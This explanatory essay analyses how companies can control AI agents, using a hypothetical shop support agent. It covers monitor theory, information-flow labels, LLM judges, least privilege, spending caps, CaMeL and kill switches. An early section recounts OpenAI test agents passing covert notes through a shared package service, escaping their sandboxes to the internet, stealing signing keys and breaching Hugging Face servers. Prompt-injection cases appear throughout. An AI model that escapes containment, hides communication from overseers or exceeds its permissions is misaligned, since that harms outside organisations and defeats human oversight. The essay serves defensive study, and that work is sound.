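| Agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate | They could all write to one internal service that supplied software packages | Agents began leaving each other notes in May |
| Network controls kept the sandboxes off the internet | The package service had internet access of its own, and flaws that nobody knew about | Agents reached the internet by 26 May |
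| Repairs on 5 and 6 July had secured the package service | The service had another unknown flaw | Agents were back on the internet on 8 July |
| Monitors read the reasoning that models write out before they act | Nobody had applied the monitors to these tests | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after the intrusion |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents wrote the first notes without breaking in, using a shared credential that the company had given them for fetching packages. The package service was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that every mechanism shared by several users is a potential path for information between them.

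The network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out through the package service, which the controls trusted. Lampson's second rule covers this case. Confining the agents was not enough because the service was neither trustworthy nor confined.

The condition about tampering also failed. Agents made themselves administrators of the package service in June, and in July they obtained the secret key it used to sign its credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found a leftover copy of that key and used it to become administrators again. Tallam's architecture, like most designs of its kind, assumes that attackers don't have the keys.

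Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also copied four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of its machines. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test itself, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before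 the breach, but an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Outside investigators have confirmed only part of OpenAI's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at that week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evidence for May and June, when most of the warnings came, is largely OpenAI's own account.

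These were very capable models assigned to find and exploit flaws, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' agents run under. The incident therefore can't show how likely a shop's support agent is to get around its control plane. But the weaknesses were ordinary. Many companies have an internal service that everything can reach and that has its own internet connection, and many monitor only some of their systems.

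OpenAI eventually removed the package service from that research environment, which closed the route instead of guarding it. Its report advises companies to use several independent controls for each purpose and to assume that none is fully robust. It also advises them to keep testing their guarantees by trying to break them, because a few unrelated changes over several weeks can accidentally open a gap.

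On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents it was testing had, like OpenAI's, reached real organisations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. Some of these agents broke out of test environments, while others faked results or acted against their users' intentions, so the figure covers more than failed boundaries. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models themselves.

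## What a rule can tell from the action it sees

Suppose the shop has closed every forgotten route, so that each refund and email reaches an intact check before it takes effect. The check still applies only the rules that the shop wrote. The second premise is that those rules can separate harmful actions from harmless ones. That depends partly on somebody thinking of the right rules, but there is also a mathematical limit on what a check can enforce by watching an agent act.

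### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out this limit for monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

Call one complete run of the agent an execution, σ, and treat it as a list of actions that may go on forever. Some policies judge each execution on its own, and Schneider calls these properties. Write P̂(σ) when σ is acceptable. A safety property is one that meets this condition, where σ′ is finite and σ′ ≤ σ means that σ begins with σ′:

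∀σ: ¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ≤ σ: ∀τ ≥ σ′: ¬P̂(τ)

A rule is a safety property if every execution that breaks it does so by some finite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can make the execution acceptable. "No refund above 40 dollars" is a safety property because the first refund above 40 dollars permanently breaks it. The monitor can therefore halt the agent just before that refund.

"Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the agent might still reply, so no finite stretch of behaviour proves a violation. Halting the agent wouldn't produce a reply either. Schneider gives an example from online commerce. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else until it has delivered what a customer paid for, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

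Schneider proved that monitors of this class can enforce only safety properties. They can't enforce every safety property, though. "Every complaint gets an answer within 48 hours" is a safety property, because a violation is definite once 48 hours pass without an answer. The monitor can't enforce it, because halting the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing.

The term "safety property" is misleading, because such a property need not be related to preventing losses. For example, "Never email a customer whose surname begins with K" is a safety property. Schneider's result helps the shop work out which rules a check can enforce, but not whether obeying them would keep anyone safe.

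### Reading, then sending

Schneider's simplest example is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The shop could adopt a version that blocks the support agent from emailing anyone outside the shop once it has read customer data. The check has to record only whether the agent has read that data, so it can work as a machine with two states, which Schneider calls a security automaton.

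| State | Agent asks to read customer data | Agent asks to email an outsider | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: nothing read | Allow, and move to q₁ | Allow | Allow |
| q₁: data read | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The monitor in Schneider's proof halts the program at a violation. Schneider adds that also allowing the monitor to let the program try a different step doesn't change which policies it can enforce. The check can therefore refuse the email and let the agent carry on with the refund.

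Suppose a complaint contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's details to a stranger. The agent reads the customer's record to handle the complaint, which moves the check to q₁. If the agent then follows the instruction, the check blocks the email. It also blocks an email that the agent addresses to the wrong person by mistake.

The rule also stops much of the agent's ordinary work. The customer with the broken kettle counts as someone outside the shop, and the agent has to read her record before it can refund her. The rule therefore blocks the email telling her the money is on its way. It also blocks a question to the manufacturer about the fault and a message to the courier about collecting the kettle. The agent can send only what it writes before looking anything up, such as an acknowledgement.

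The rule's guarantee also depends on how the shop defines reading and sending. Schneider points out that the definition of sending has to include every way of sending a message, including any obscure ones. If the agent can add a note that the courier will see on the parcel, that counts as sending. The definition of customer data, on the other hand, can be too broad. Complaints usually contain a name and an address, and if that makes them customer data, the agent can't even acknowledge a complaint after reading it.

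The shop must also decide when the check returns to q₀. The agent can send out data it read during an earlier complaint if the check resets whenever a complaint closes but the agent keeps its notes from one complaint to the next.

### Why the check can't enforce exactly what the shop wants

The shop wants to keep customer information from people who shouldn't have it, not to block emails just because they follow a read. No safety property expresses exactly that goal.

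Suppose the agent writes to the courier, "Please deliver after 6 pm." If it asks for this with every parcel, the courier learns nothing about the customer. If it asks only when the customer's record shows that she works during the day, the courier learns that her home may be empty until evening. The email is identical in both cases. The cases differ only in what the agent would have written if the record had been different, and the check can't observe that because that execution never happened.

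One way to state the requirement is to compare pairs of executions. Let S be the set of all executions the agent could produce. Let in(σ) be everything the agent receives in σ except the confidential records, and let out(σ) be everything that outsiders receive:

∀σ, τ ∈ S: in(σ) = in(τ) ⇒ out(σ) = out(τ)

If two runs differ only in the confidential records, outsiders must receive the same thing in both. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each possible email would have to be as likely in one run as in the other.

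In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider introduced the name "hyperproperties" for requirements on whole sets of executions. Secure information flow is one example. Another is a service-level agreement that promises an average response time, because one response can't show whether the average is acceptable. Checking a hyperproperty requires relating several executions to one another. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys formal languages for writing such requirements and algorithms for checking them, including by monitoring.

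The shop could test for leaks by replaying a complaint with a different customer record and comparing the emails. This test would be useful, but running it before approving each email would be slow, and it would cover only the records the shop tried.

A live check therefore has to enforce a substitute policy. According to Schneider, monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy, which rules out the leaks along with some harmless behaviour. A stricter policy never breaks a safety property, since it only removes executions. The extreme case is a policy that permits nothing. The two-state rule permits more, but under it the customer still doesn't get her confirmation.

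### Labels on data

Labels can fix part of this. If each piece of data carries a label identifying the customer it concerns, the check can compare the labels on an email with its recipient. Text with the kettle customer's label may go only to her, so she gets her confirmation and the stranger doesn't get her record. This rule is still a safety property, because a single email whose labels don't match its recipient proves a violation.

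The difficult part is keeping the labels attached to the data as it passes through a language model. Ordinary code that copies an address from a record into a form can copy the label too. But anything a model has read may influence any word it writes, so the cautious approach is to give its output the labels of everything it has read. If the agent has read two customers' records, its next email carries both labels, and the check has to block it from going to either customer.

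Tallam suggests avoiding this with a rule that bars an agent from retrieving more than one customer's records in the same session. The shop could handle refunds by starting a new session for each complaint, but the agent couldn't then look for a pattern in fifty complaints about cracked kettles and report it to the manufacturer. That would need an exception, and somebody would have to decide that the report was fit to send, perhaps after replacing the names with codes. The courier needs an exception too, because it can't deliver a parcel without an address. Each exception depends on a judgement that the check can't verify.

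Some products don't enforce labels. As of May 2026, Microsoft listed this as a limitation of its Agent Governance Toolkit. In Microsoft's example, an agent uses a permitted search to find a confidential personnel document, then summarises it in a permitted chat message. Microsoft suggests adding a separate system that labels documents before the agent reads them, or searching outgoing text for patterns typical of personal data. A pattern search can find a phone number but would probably miss a sentence implying that a customer is ill.

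### Monitors that change what the agent does

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than allow an action or halt the agent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert their own. They required such a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything that takes effect obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the effect of executions that already obey the policy.

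A monitor of this kind can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the whole series is acceptable. Suppose the shop wants every refund to have an entry in its accounts, and the agent usually issues the refund first. A refund without an entry isn't a definite violation, because the entry may still come, so this policy is not a safety property. The monitor can hold the refund until the agent writes the entry, then release both. The shop could also get most of the benefit from an ordinary safety property that requires the entry to come first.

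Ligatti and colleagues proved that these monitors can enforce any policy in a larger class, the renewal properties, provided that a computer can decide whether each finite execution is acceptable and that doing nothing is acceptable. For every endless execution σ, a renewal property satisfies:

P̂(σ) ⇔ the set {σ′ ≤ σ : P̂(σ′)} is infinite

Under a renewal property, an acceptable execution keeps reaching points where everything so far is in order, and the monitor can then release what it has held. Every safety property is a renewal property. But a rule that every complaint must eventually close is not one if complaints overlap, because at least one complaint may always be open and the monitor might never reach a point where it can release anything.

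This extra power helps less with an agent that deals with the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide not to have sent it. Much of an agent's work is like this, because its next step depends on a real answer from somebody else.

Besides permitting or denying an action, Tallam's architecture can also pause it, refer it to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, rewrite the request, wait for a condition or roll back earlier steps. Rolling back a step means taking another action that reverses it, such as restoring a cancelled meeting. Tallam accepts that some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, and requires the policy to authorise these explicitly, so whoever writes the policy has to decide which ones to allow.

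### The form of an action and its meaning

None of these monitors receives information about whether the customer deserves the refund, which matters most. Suppose two customers report broken kettles, but one of the kettles works. In both cases the agent requests the same 40-dollar refund, on a real order, to the person who placed it.

Let v(a) be the information the check receives about an action a, and let d be the rule, so the check's answer is d(v(a)). If v(a) = v(b), the answers for a and b must be the same. The shop therefore can't write a rule that separates an honest request from a dishonest one if the check receives the same information about both.

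The shop can give the check more information, such as a photograph of the damage, a report from the courier or a count of the customer's earlier refunds. Each of these is only a proxy for whether the refund is deserved. A photograph may show somebody else's kettle. A limit of one refund a month stops some cheats, but it also turns away an honest customer who receives two broken parcels in the same month.

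In a more dangerous example from Microsoft, a warehouse robot requests permission to move to a location where a person is standing. The toolkit has no information about where people are, and it approves the move because the policy allows it. Microsoft also says that the toolkit can't detect whether the text an agent passes to a permitted tool is hallucinated, meaning made up by the model. The email about the cracked kettle is a similar case.

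How much this matters depends on the type of action. Much of the harm from a wrong refund depends on its amount, which the check receives as a number. An email may do most of its harm through what its words mean to the reader, which a rule about recipients doesn't check.

### Harm made of permitted steps

Actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. In another of Microsoft's examples, the policy allows an agent to read a database and to post chat messages, so the agent could read the customer list and post it in a public channel. As of May 2026, the toolkit did not connect the two actions. Microsoft was working on rules for sequences of actions and on a feature that would have agents declare their plans for the toolkit to approve. In the meantime, it suggested limiting the number of tool calls and searching outgoing text for personal data.

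A monitor can handle some of these cases, as the two-state machine does when it refuses an email because of an earlier read. Basin (2012) confirms that rules based on the history of a program's actions belong to the class that Schneider described. A similar rule can stop an agent from splitting a large refund to get around the 40-dollar limit. If the agent tries to issue three 30-dollar credits, a check that keeps a running total for the order will refuse the second. Schneider found that some policies would in theory need unlimited memory, but that the ones that matter in real systems don't seem to need much.

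The harder problem is identifying the harmful combinations in advance. The shop's three tools form only nine ordered pairs, but 50 tools form 2,500 pairs and 125,000 sequences of three. Most are harmless, and whether a particular one is harmful often depends on the data involved.

The five-plane architecture that Tallam proposed in June 2026 gives these decisions to one component, the reasoning plane. It receives the agent's plan, the session history, and the chain of people and agents on whose behalf the agent is acting. The other four planes, which cover networks, identities, the machines that agents run on, and data, carry out the decision using tools the company already has.

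Some of the architecture's rules depend on the session's history. For example, after an agent reads a confidential document, the reasoning plane can remove its permission to send anything outside for the rest of the session. This is the two-state machine again, with the agent's current permissions as the state. Such a rule blocks the same legitimate emails unless the policy makes exceptions or refers them to a person.

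Other rules apply to the plan before the agent starts. Tallam describes a user who asks an agent to "clean up my calendar for next week". The agent has permission to cancel any single meeting, but a rule can send a plan that cancels more than a set number to the user for approval. Checking the plan is especially useful when the early steps are irreversible, because a rule that checks only past actions may not be triggered until some of the damage is done.

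Tallam considers it most valuable to check an agent when it forms its plan, but says that few of the programs that run agents expose this stage. Some agents choose each step only after they get the result of the last one, so they have no complete plan to check. An agent may also depart from its stated plan, which is a good reason to keep checking individual steps, as Tallam's design does.

Tallam also claims that the architecture stops these threats through general mechanisms rather than special-case rules. That seems too generous, because somebody still has to write the rule against sending after a confidential read and choose the number of meetings, even if the mechanisms that apply them are general. If nobody thinks of a combination, the reasoning plane has no basis for refusing it.

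Tallam's example of a support agent has a similar gap. Approval depends on whether an action pays out money, whatever the action is called. This improves on a rule that mentions only refunds, which the agent could avoid by issuing a credit instead. But if every payout needs approval, staff have to approve each 40-dollar refund. If only large payouts need it, the check has to add up the small ones, and tying approval to payouts doesn't do that by itself.

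### What the measurements cover

Tallam built the core of the decision-making component and tested it with a simulated agent and simulated enforcement.

| What Tallam tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether an agent's authority was limited to what everyone in the chain above it held | Correct in all 5,000 randomly generated chains |
| Attempts to pass on authority that the sender did not have | All 5,000 rejected |
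| Time per decision, with 32 rules | About 5 to 15 millionths of a second on average, and under 20 in 99 percent of cases |
| Whether a reconstruction from incomplete records left out anything the agent had done | It left out nothing in 1,000 simulated workflows |
| Detection of a deleted record, in 2,000 trials | 88.2 percent with linked records alone, 100 percent with a periodic signed statement of the latest entry |

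These results are good evidence that the code does what Tallam designed it to do, with one exception. The paper's definition requires that a reconstruction never become wider as more records arrive, but the reported test showed that it never shrank, which is a different property.

The measurements don't show how many harmful sequences the architecture would stop. Tallam replayed an attack in which an agent reads a confidential document and then tries to send a message, and the component removed the agent's permission to send messages outside, as intended. But this was a scripted case with a rule written for it. Tallam proposes a broader test based on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and leaves the full evaluation to future work.

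Tallam also gives no measurement of how often the architecture would refuse legitimate actions. This matters because Tallam claims that safety and usefulness mostly don't conflict, since companies will deploy only the agents they can govern. That may be true, but a check that blocked most of the shop's emails would make the agent much less useful. Tallam also acknowledges that no existing policy language can fully express the rules the architecture needs, and leaves designing one for later.

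### A second model as judge

Instead of writing a rule for every case, the shop could have a second language model review the agent's requests. This model could compare the draft email with the complaint and the photograph. It might flag a kettle with a cracked base as dangerous, even though no rule mentions cracks. It might also flag a harmful combination of actions that nobody had listed.

The shop would get wider coverage, but with an error rate instead of a guarantee. Tallam's component always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and staff can trace a refusal to the rule that caused it. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its explanation may not reveal why it gave them. Microsoft similarly distinguishes the "deterministic policy enforcement" its toolkit provides from "probabilistic guardrails", and recommends using the toolkit with a separate layer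 that filters the model's inputs and outputs.

Suppose the agent requests 10,000 actions a month, 20 of them harmful, and the judge refuses 95 percent of the harmful actions and 2 percent of the harmless ones. The judge would stop 19 harmful actions and miss one, but it would also refuse about 200 harmless actions, so roughly nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. The shop might accept this if a person could review the refusals quickly, but it still couldn't claim that a harmful action was impossible.

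An error rate measured on ordinary requests may also understate how often the judge fails when somebody is trying to deceive it. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, at least one of 14 attempts would succeed about 51 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better. A fixed 40-dollar limit, by contrast, would refuse a 4,000-dollar request every time. The judge also has to read the customer's message, so hidden instructions in it might mislead the judge as well as the agent. If both use the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

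The shop can use both methods without losing the guarantees of its fixed rules if the judge can only add refusals. Schneider showed that monitors working together enforce all of their policies, and that further refusals never break a safety property. If the judge mistakenly approves a $4,000 refund, the fixed limit still stops it. Mistakenly refusing a legitimate action usually causes delay, but refusing to send a recall notice could endanger customers.

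But suppose the two-state machine blocks too many emails, so the shop lets the judge overrule it and release the ones that look harmless. Whether customer data stays inside the shop then depends on how often the judge is wrong. Less obviously, the protection also depends on a model's accuracy if a language model assigns the labels on customer data. Even if the check compares labels and recipients perfectly, it will let a record go to the wrong person if the model has put the wrong customer's name on it.

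## Narrowing trust: how much harm remains possible

Some harmful actions will get past any rules the shop writes, because nobody thought of them or because a model mislabeled a record. The third premise is therefore that the actions still permitted can do only tolerable harm before somebody stops the agent. The shop can calculate its worst case for refunds fairly easily, but the worst case for customer data is much harder to calculate.

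### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information also described the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user has only the permissions its job requires. An accident or an intruder can then do no more damage than those permissions allow.

For the shop's agent, that means one customer's record and orders, and only until the complaint closes. Giving it the whole customer database would be less work to set up, but this is a common mistake. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government agencies, warns that organisations often grant permissions too broadly when they design a system. One of its examples is a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

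The guidance also describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions once, when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's permissions, and approves payments. The logs show a trusted agent at work, so nobody notices for some time.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, because nobody can list in advance which permissions the agent will need. Tallam suggests adjusting permissions as the work proceeds. If the agent picks a tool whose usual permissions are broader than the current step requires, the control plane can reduce them for that one call.

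### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in 1988, after a problem at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user without access to the billing records gave the compiler the name of that file as the place to put some output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but not whether the user was.

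Security researchers often solve this with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and grant the right to use it. Under this scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and he had no token for the billing records.

The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose somebody writes, "Please refund order 1187," but a different customer placed that order. If the agent can refund any order, a check on its permissions will allow the refund. The shop could instead give the agent a token for each of a customer's orders when she logs in, and let it refund only orders it has a token for. This would stop her from getting a refund on someone else's order, but she could still make a false claim about one of her own.

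### Authority that can only shrink

Agents often pass work to other agents. Attenuation is the rule that whoever delegates authority can pass on all or part of it, but never more. In Tallam's architecture, a policy that would add a permission during delegation is invalid, so the control plane rejects it before it can apply to any request.

If K₀ is the set of actions open to the person who started the task, and K₁ to Kₙ are the sets for the agents that follow, the last agent's authority A is the intersection of them all, leaving out any permission that has expired:

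A = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose the shop's support manager gives a task to a planning agent, which calls a payment agent that also works for the accounts department.

| Link in the chain | Refunds | Other permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Support manager | Up to 200 dollars | Read customer records, email customers |
| Planning agent | Up to 200 dollars | Read customer records |
| Payment agent | Up to 1,000 dollars | Pay suppliers |
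| Intersection | Up to 200 dollars | None |

For this task, the payment agent can refund up to 200 dollars and do nothing else. It can't pay a supplier, even though the accounts department lets it do so for other work.

Tallam argues that this rules out the confused deputy by construction. That seems too strong for a support agent. The intersection covers only those in the chain, and a fraudster who hides an instruction in a complaint isn't in it, so the agent can still act on that instruction with all the authority the manager delegated. The shop could add the customer to the chain, but customers have no authority to issue refunds, so the intersection would be empty and the agent couldn't help anyone. A support agent's job is to use authority on behalf of people who don't have it, as Hardy's compiler did when it recorded statistics in a directory its users couldn't write to.

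Limits on delegation can also interfere with ordinary work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such limits on AgentDojo, the benchmark Tallam proposed to use, and reported an "interactive cost" of 8.6 percentage points. For its security test, it inserted harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. This is a sensible way to test a control plane, because the result depends mostly on enforcement rather than on whether a particular model is tricked.

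### How much money the shop could lose

Suppose the shop starts selling coffee machines and raises its refund limit from 40 to 200 dollars. One night the agent begins issuing undeserved refunds at its top speed of 50 an hour, and the staff take six hours to notice. The most it could pay out is:

200 dollars × 50 refunds an hour × 6 hours = 60,000 dollars

A cap of 5,000 dollars a day on total refunds cuts this loss to 5,000 dollars. The agent would reach the cap after 25 refunds, or half an hour, and could issue no more that day. If the six hours ran past midnight, though, the cap would reset and the loss could reach 10,000 dollars.

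This guarantee holds only if every payout counts towards the cap, including store credit and replacement goods, and the control plane sets money aside for each refund before paying it. Without that second step, two simultaneous refunds could both draw on the last 200 dollars.

A cap on each agent protects a large company less. If a retailer runs a hundred of these agents, each with its own 5,000-dollar cap, together they can lose 500,000 dollars a day, for example because they all run the same faulty model. A single 5,000-dollar cap for the whole group would restore the original bound, but if legitimate refunds came to 200,000 dollars a day, it would run out within the first hour. A shared cap of 250,000 dollars would be workable and would still halve the worst case. It can be lower than the sum of the separate caps because the agents are unlikely to all have their busiest day at once.

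The daily cap also doesn't limit the total loss if nobody notices the fraud. A fraudster who takes 1,000 dollars a day for 90 days gets 90,000 dollars, more than the agent could have paid out in the original six hours. Once the agent reaches the cap, it turns away honest customers until the next day, so a fraudster could use up the allowance just to cause trouble. The shop should at least have the control plane raise an alarm when refunds approach the cap, which might shorten the six hours to half an hour.

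### Why a leak is different

An agent that can read the whole customer table and send email to anyone could attach the names and addresses of 50,000 customers to a single message. At about 100 bytes per customer, the attachment would be about 5 megabytes, which many email services accept.

The refund calculation worked because each refund had a maximum value, but the harm from this email has no such limit. Restricting the agent to 50 emails an hour doesn't help, because one is enough to cause the harm. Noticing after six minutes would be little better than noticing after six hours, because switching the agent off wouldn't affect the copy the stranger already has.

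The shop can restore some limit by restricting what the agent can read. If the agent handles 60 complaints a day and can open only one customer's record for each, it can leak at most 60 records a day. But the harm from one leaked record varies enormously. A single address could be enough for a violent former partner to find a customer. Limiting the number of actions isn't enough for harms that nobody would accept even once, including catastrophic ones.

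### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The shop can also restrict who influences the agent. The best-known design for this is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 and which builds on an earlier proposal by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison (2025) explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with an example much like this one, in which an employee tells the agent, "Find the courier's address in the last email and remind them about tomorrow's collection."

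1. **Plan.** A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts an address from it and sends a reminder to that address.
2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program line by line and fetches the email. The planning model never receives the email's text.
3. **Extract.** A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
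4. **Tag.** The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so the interpreter treats it as equally untrustworthy.
5. **Check.** Before the interpreter sends the reminder, a policy examines the labels. It lets a message go to a known address and can ask the employee about an unknown one.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer table to a stranger, the second model may well be fooled, but the program has no step that reads the table, and the second model can't add one. The second model could still return the stranger's address instead of the courier's. Willison's earlier design separated the two models but left this gap, which CaMeL's labels and final check are meant to close.

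*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's branches the interpreter follows, but it can't create a new branch.

The guarantee assumes that the request itself is honest, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) identifies as a gap. This gap is serious for the shop because some of the customers who write to its support agent may be fraudsters. If the shop treats a complaint as the trusted request, a fraudster can write the agent's instructions. If it treats the complaint as untrusted, the shop has to write the request itself, perhaps "refund the order if the item arrived broken". Nobody could then use a complaint to extract the customer table,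 but a fraudster could still get a refund by claiming that a working kettle was broken.

### What CaMeL costs

Published estimates of how much work a CaMeL agent can still do vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its performance "comparable" to an unprotected agent's. Two later papers are less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with the paper's own rival design, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

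| Source | Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam, citing CaMeL's developers | AgentDojo | 77 percent, against 84 percent without it |
| *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo, with CaMeL's code adapted | 29 of 97, against 59 for SecureClaw |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Managing industrial equipment | 21.6 percentage points fewer on average, and 13.4 fewer for the two strongest models |
| Foerster and colleagues | Operating a computer | Up to 57 percent of what leading models achieve without it |

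SecureClaw's developers had a stake in the comparison, and adapting somebody else's system can make it perform worse. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL agents did reasonably well only after being given a description of every tool's output format, because the planning model has to write code for data it will never read. Such differences in set-up could explain part of the spread. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences.

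Most of the lost tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests failed because the agent committed to a plan before it had any data. If a complaint about a kettle also mentions a double charge, an ordinary agent can look into the charge, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for that. The fixed plan can also cause mistakes. In several tests, an agent that couldn't find the data another agent had requested returned data for a different period or machine, and the system kept following the original plan. At the shop, such a mistake could mean refunding the wrong order.

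The stronger models lost less, but they may also need CaMeL less. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of five models. Without CaMeL, 36.1 percent succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. They caution that the benchmark's attacks may be weaker than those of a person who adapts to the defence, and that participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. Even for the benchmark's attacks, zero successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 0.4 percent, so a guarantee is worth some loss if attackers can keep trying.

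### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction. The first two agents correctly treated it as data. The coordinating agent then included it in a message to the third agent, which treated the message as a trusted request and also emailed the summary to an outsider. Each agent kept to its own guarantee, but the system failed because the text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

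The problem extends beyond this set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee control-flow integrity for a hierarchy of two or more agents if any tool returns untrusted data. However, they tested CaMeL without its optional policies, so a rule about recipients might have stopped this email.

The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, an average of 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. In the tests on industrial equipment, the extra protection lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points.

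False information can still steer an agent towards the wrong branch of its own plan. This is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer, because a plan written in advance has to cover everything that might appear on the screen. Foerster and colleagues counted about 40 branches in a typical plan for such an agent, compared with about four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. They showed that deceptive content on a web page could make the agent follow a branch that took it to an attacker's site. Rules about tools are little help, because a click can do many different things. The researchers tried cross-checking what the agent perceived, but they regard any such defence as probabilistic.

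CaMeL also needs somebody to write and maintain its policies, and people who have to approve too many messages may stop reading them. Other designs avoid some of these problems by making the agent less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes patterns that researchers designed to prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. The shop's list of approved messages is a simple version of the same idea.

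### Stopping an agent

Oswal and Cadeddu's control plane checks a kill switch on every request. In the refund example, the agent issues 50 refunds an hour, or one request about every 72 seconds, so hardly any money would leave after somebody used the switch. Nearly all of the loss comes from the six hours before anyone knows there is a reason to use it.

The switch is much weaker if the agent holds a credential that the payment service accepts without checking with the control plane again. The agent can keep working until the credential expires. At 200 dollars a refund, a credential that lasts five minutes allows about four more refunds, or 800 dollars. One that lasts a day allows 1,200 refunds, or 240,000 dollars, because the daily cap is in the control plane and no longer applies.

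The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using credentials that expire when the job is done and checking identity and authority again for each request. They give the hypothetical example of a support agent that relies on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the old permissions to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

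Delegated authority can also outlast the reason for it. Tallam's architecture checks a delegation against the permissions the delegator had when making it. If the support manager changes jobs at noon, an agent he started at eleven keeps its authority until its permissions expire or somebody revokes them.

An operator also has to decide what "stopped" covers. The agent may have emails waiting in a queue, payments scheduled for the next morning, or other agents working on its behalf. A switch that blocks only the agent's own next request would not stop any of these.

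### Undoing what it did

Tallam's way of rolling back a step, by taking a second action that compensates for it, comes from long-running database transactions. Policies sort actions by whether compensation can reverse them fully, partly or not at all. For the shop, this might look as follows:

| Action | How to compensate | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Put a note on an order | Delete the note | Nothing, if nobody acted on it |
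| Cancel an order | Reinstate it | A delay, or no order if the stock has gone |
| Refund the wrong person | Ask for the money back | Some or all of the loss |
| Email a customer's record to a stranger | Nothing works | The whole harm |

Compensating for a mistake is harder when several agents work at the same time. If the shop's agent cancels an order by mistake and another agent sells the kettle a minute later, reinstating the order would mean taking the kettle from the second buyer. Tallam acknowledges this difficulty and proposes a standard technique for detecting such conflicts, but doesn't work out the details.

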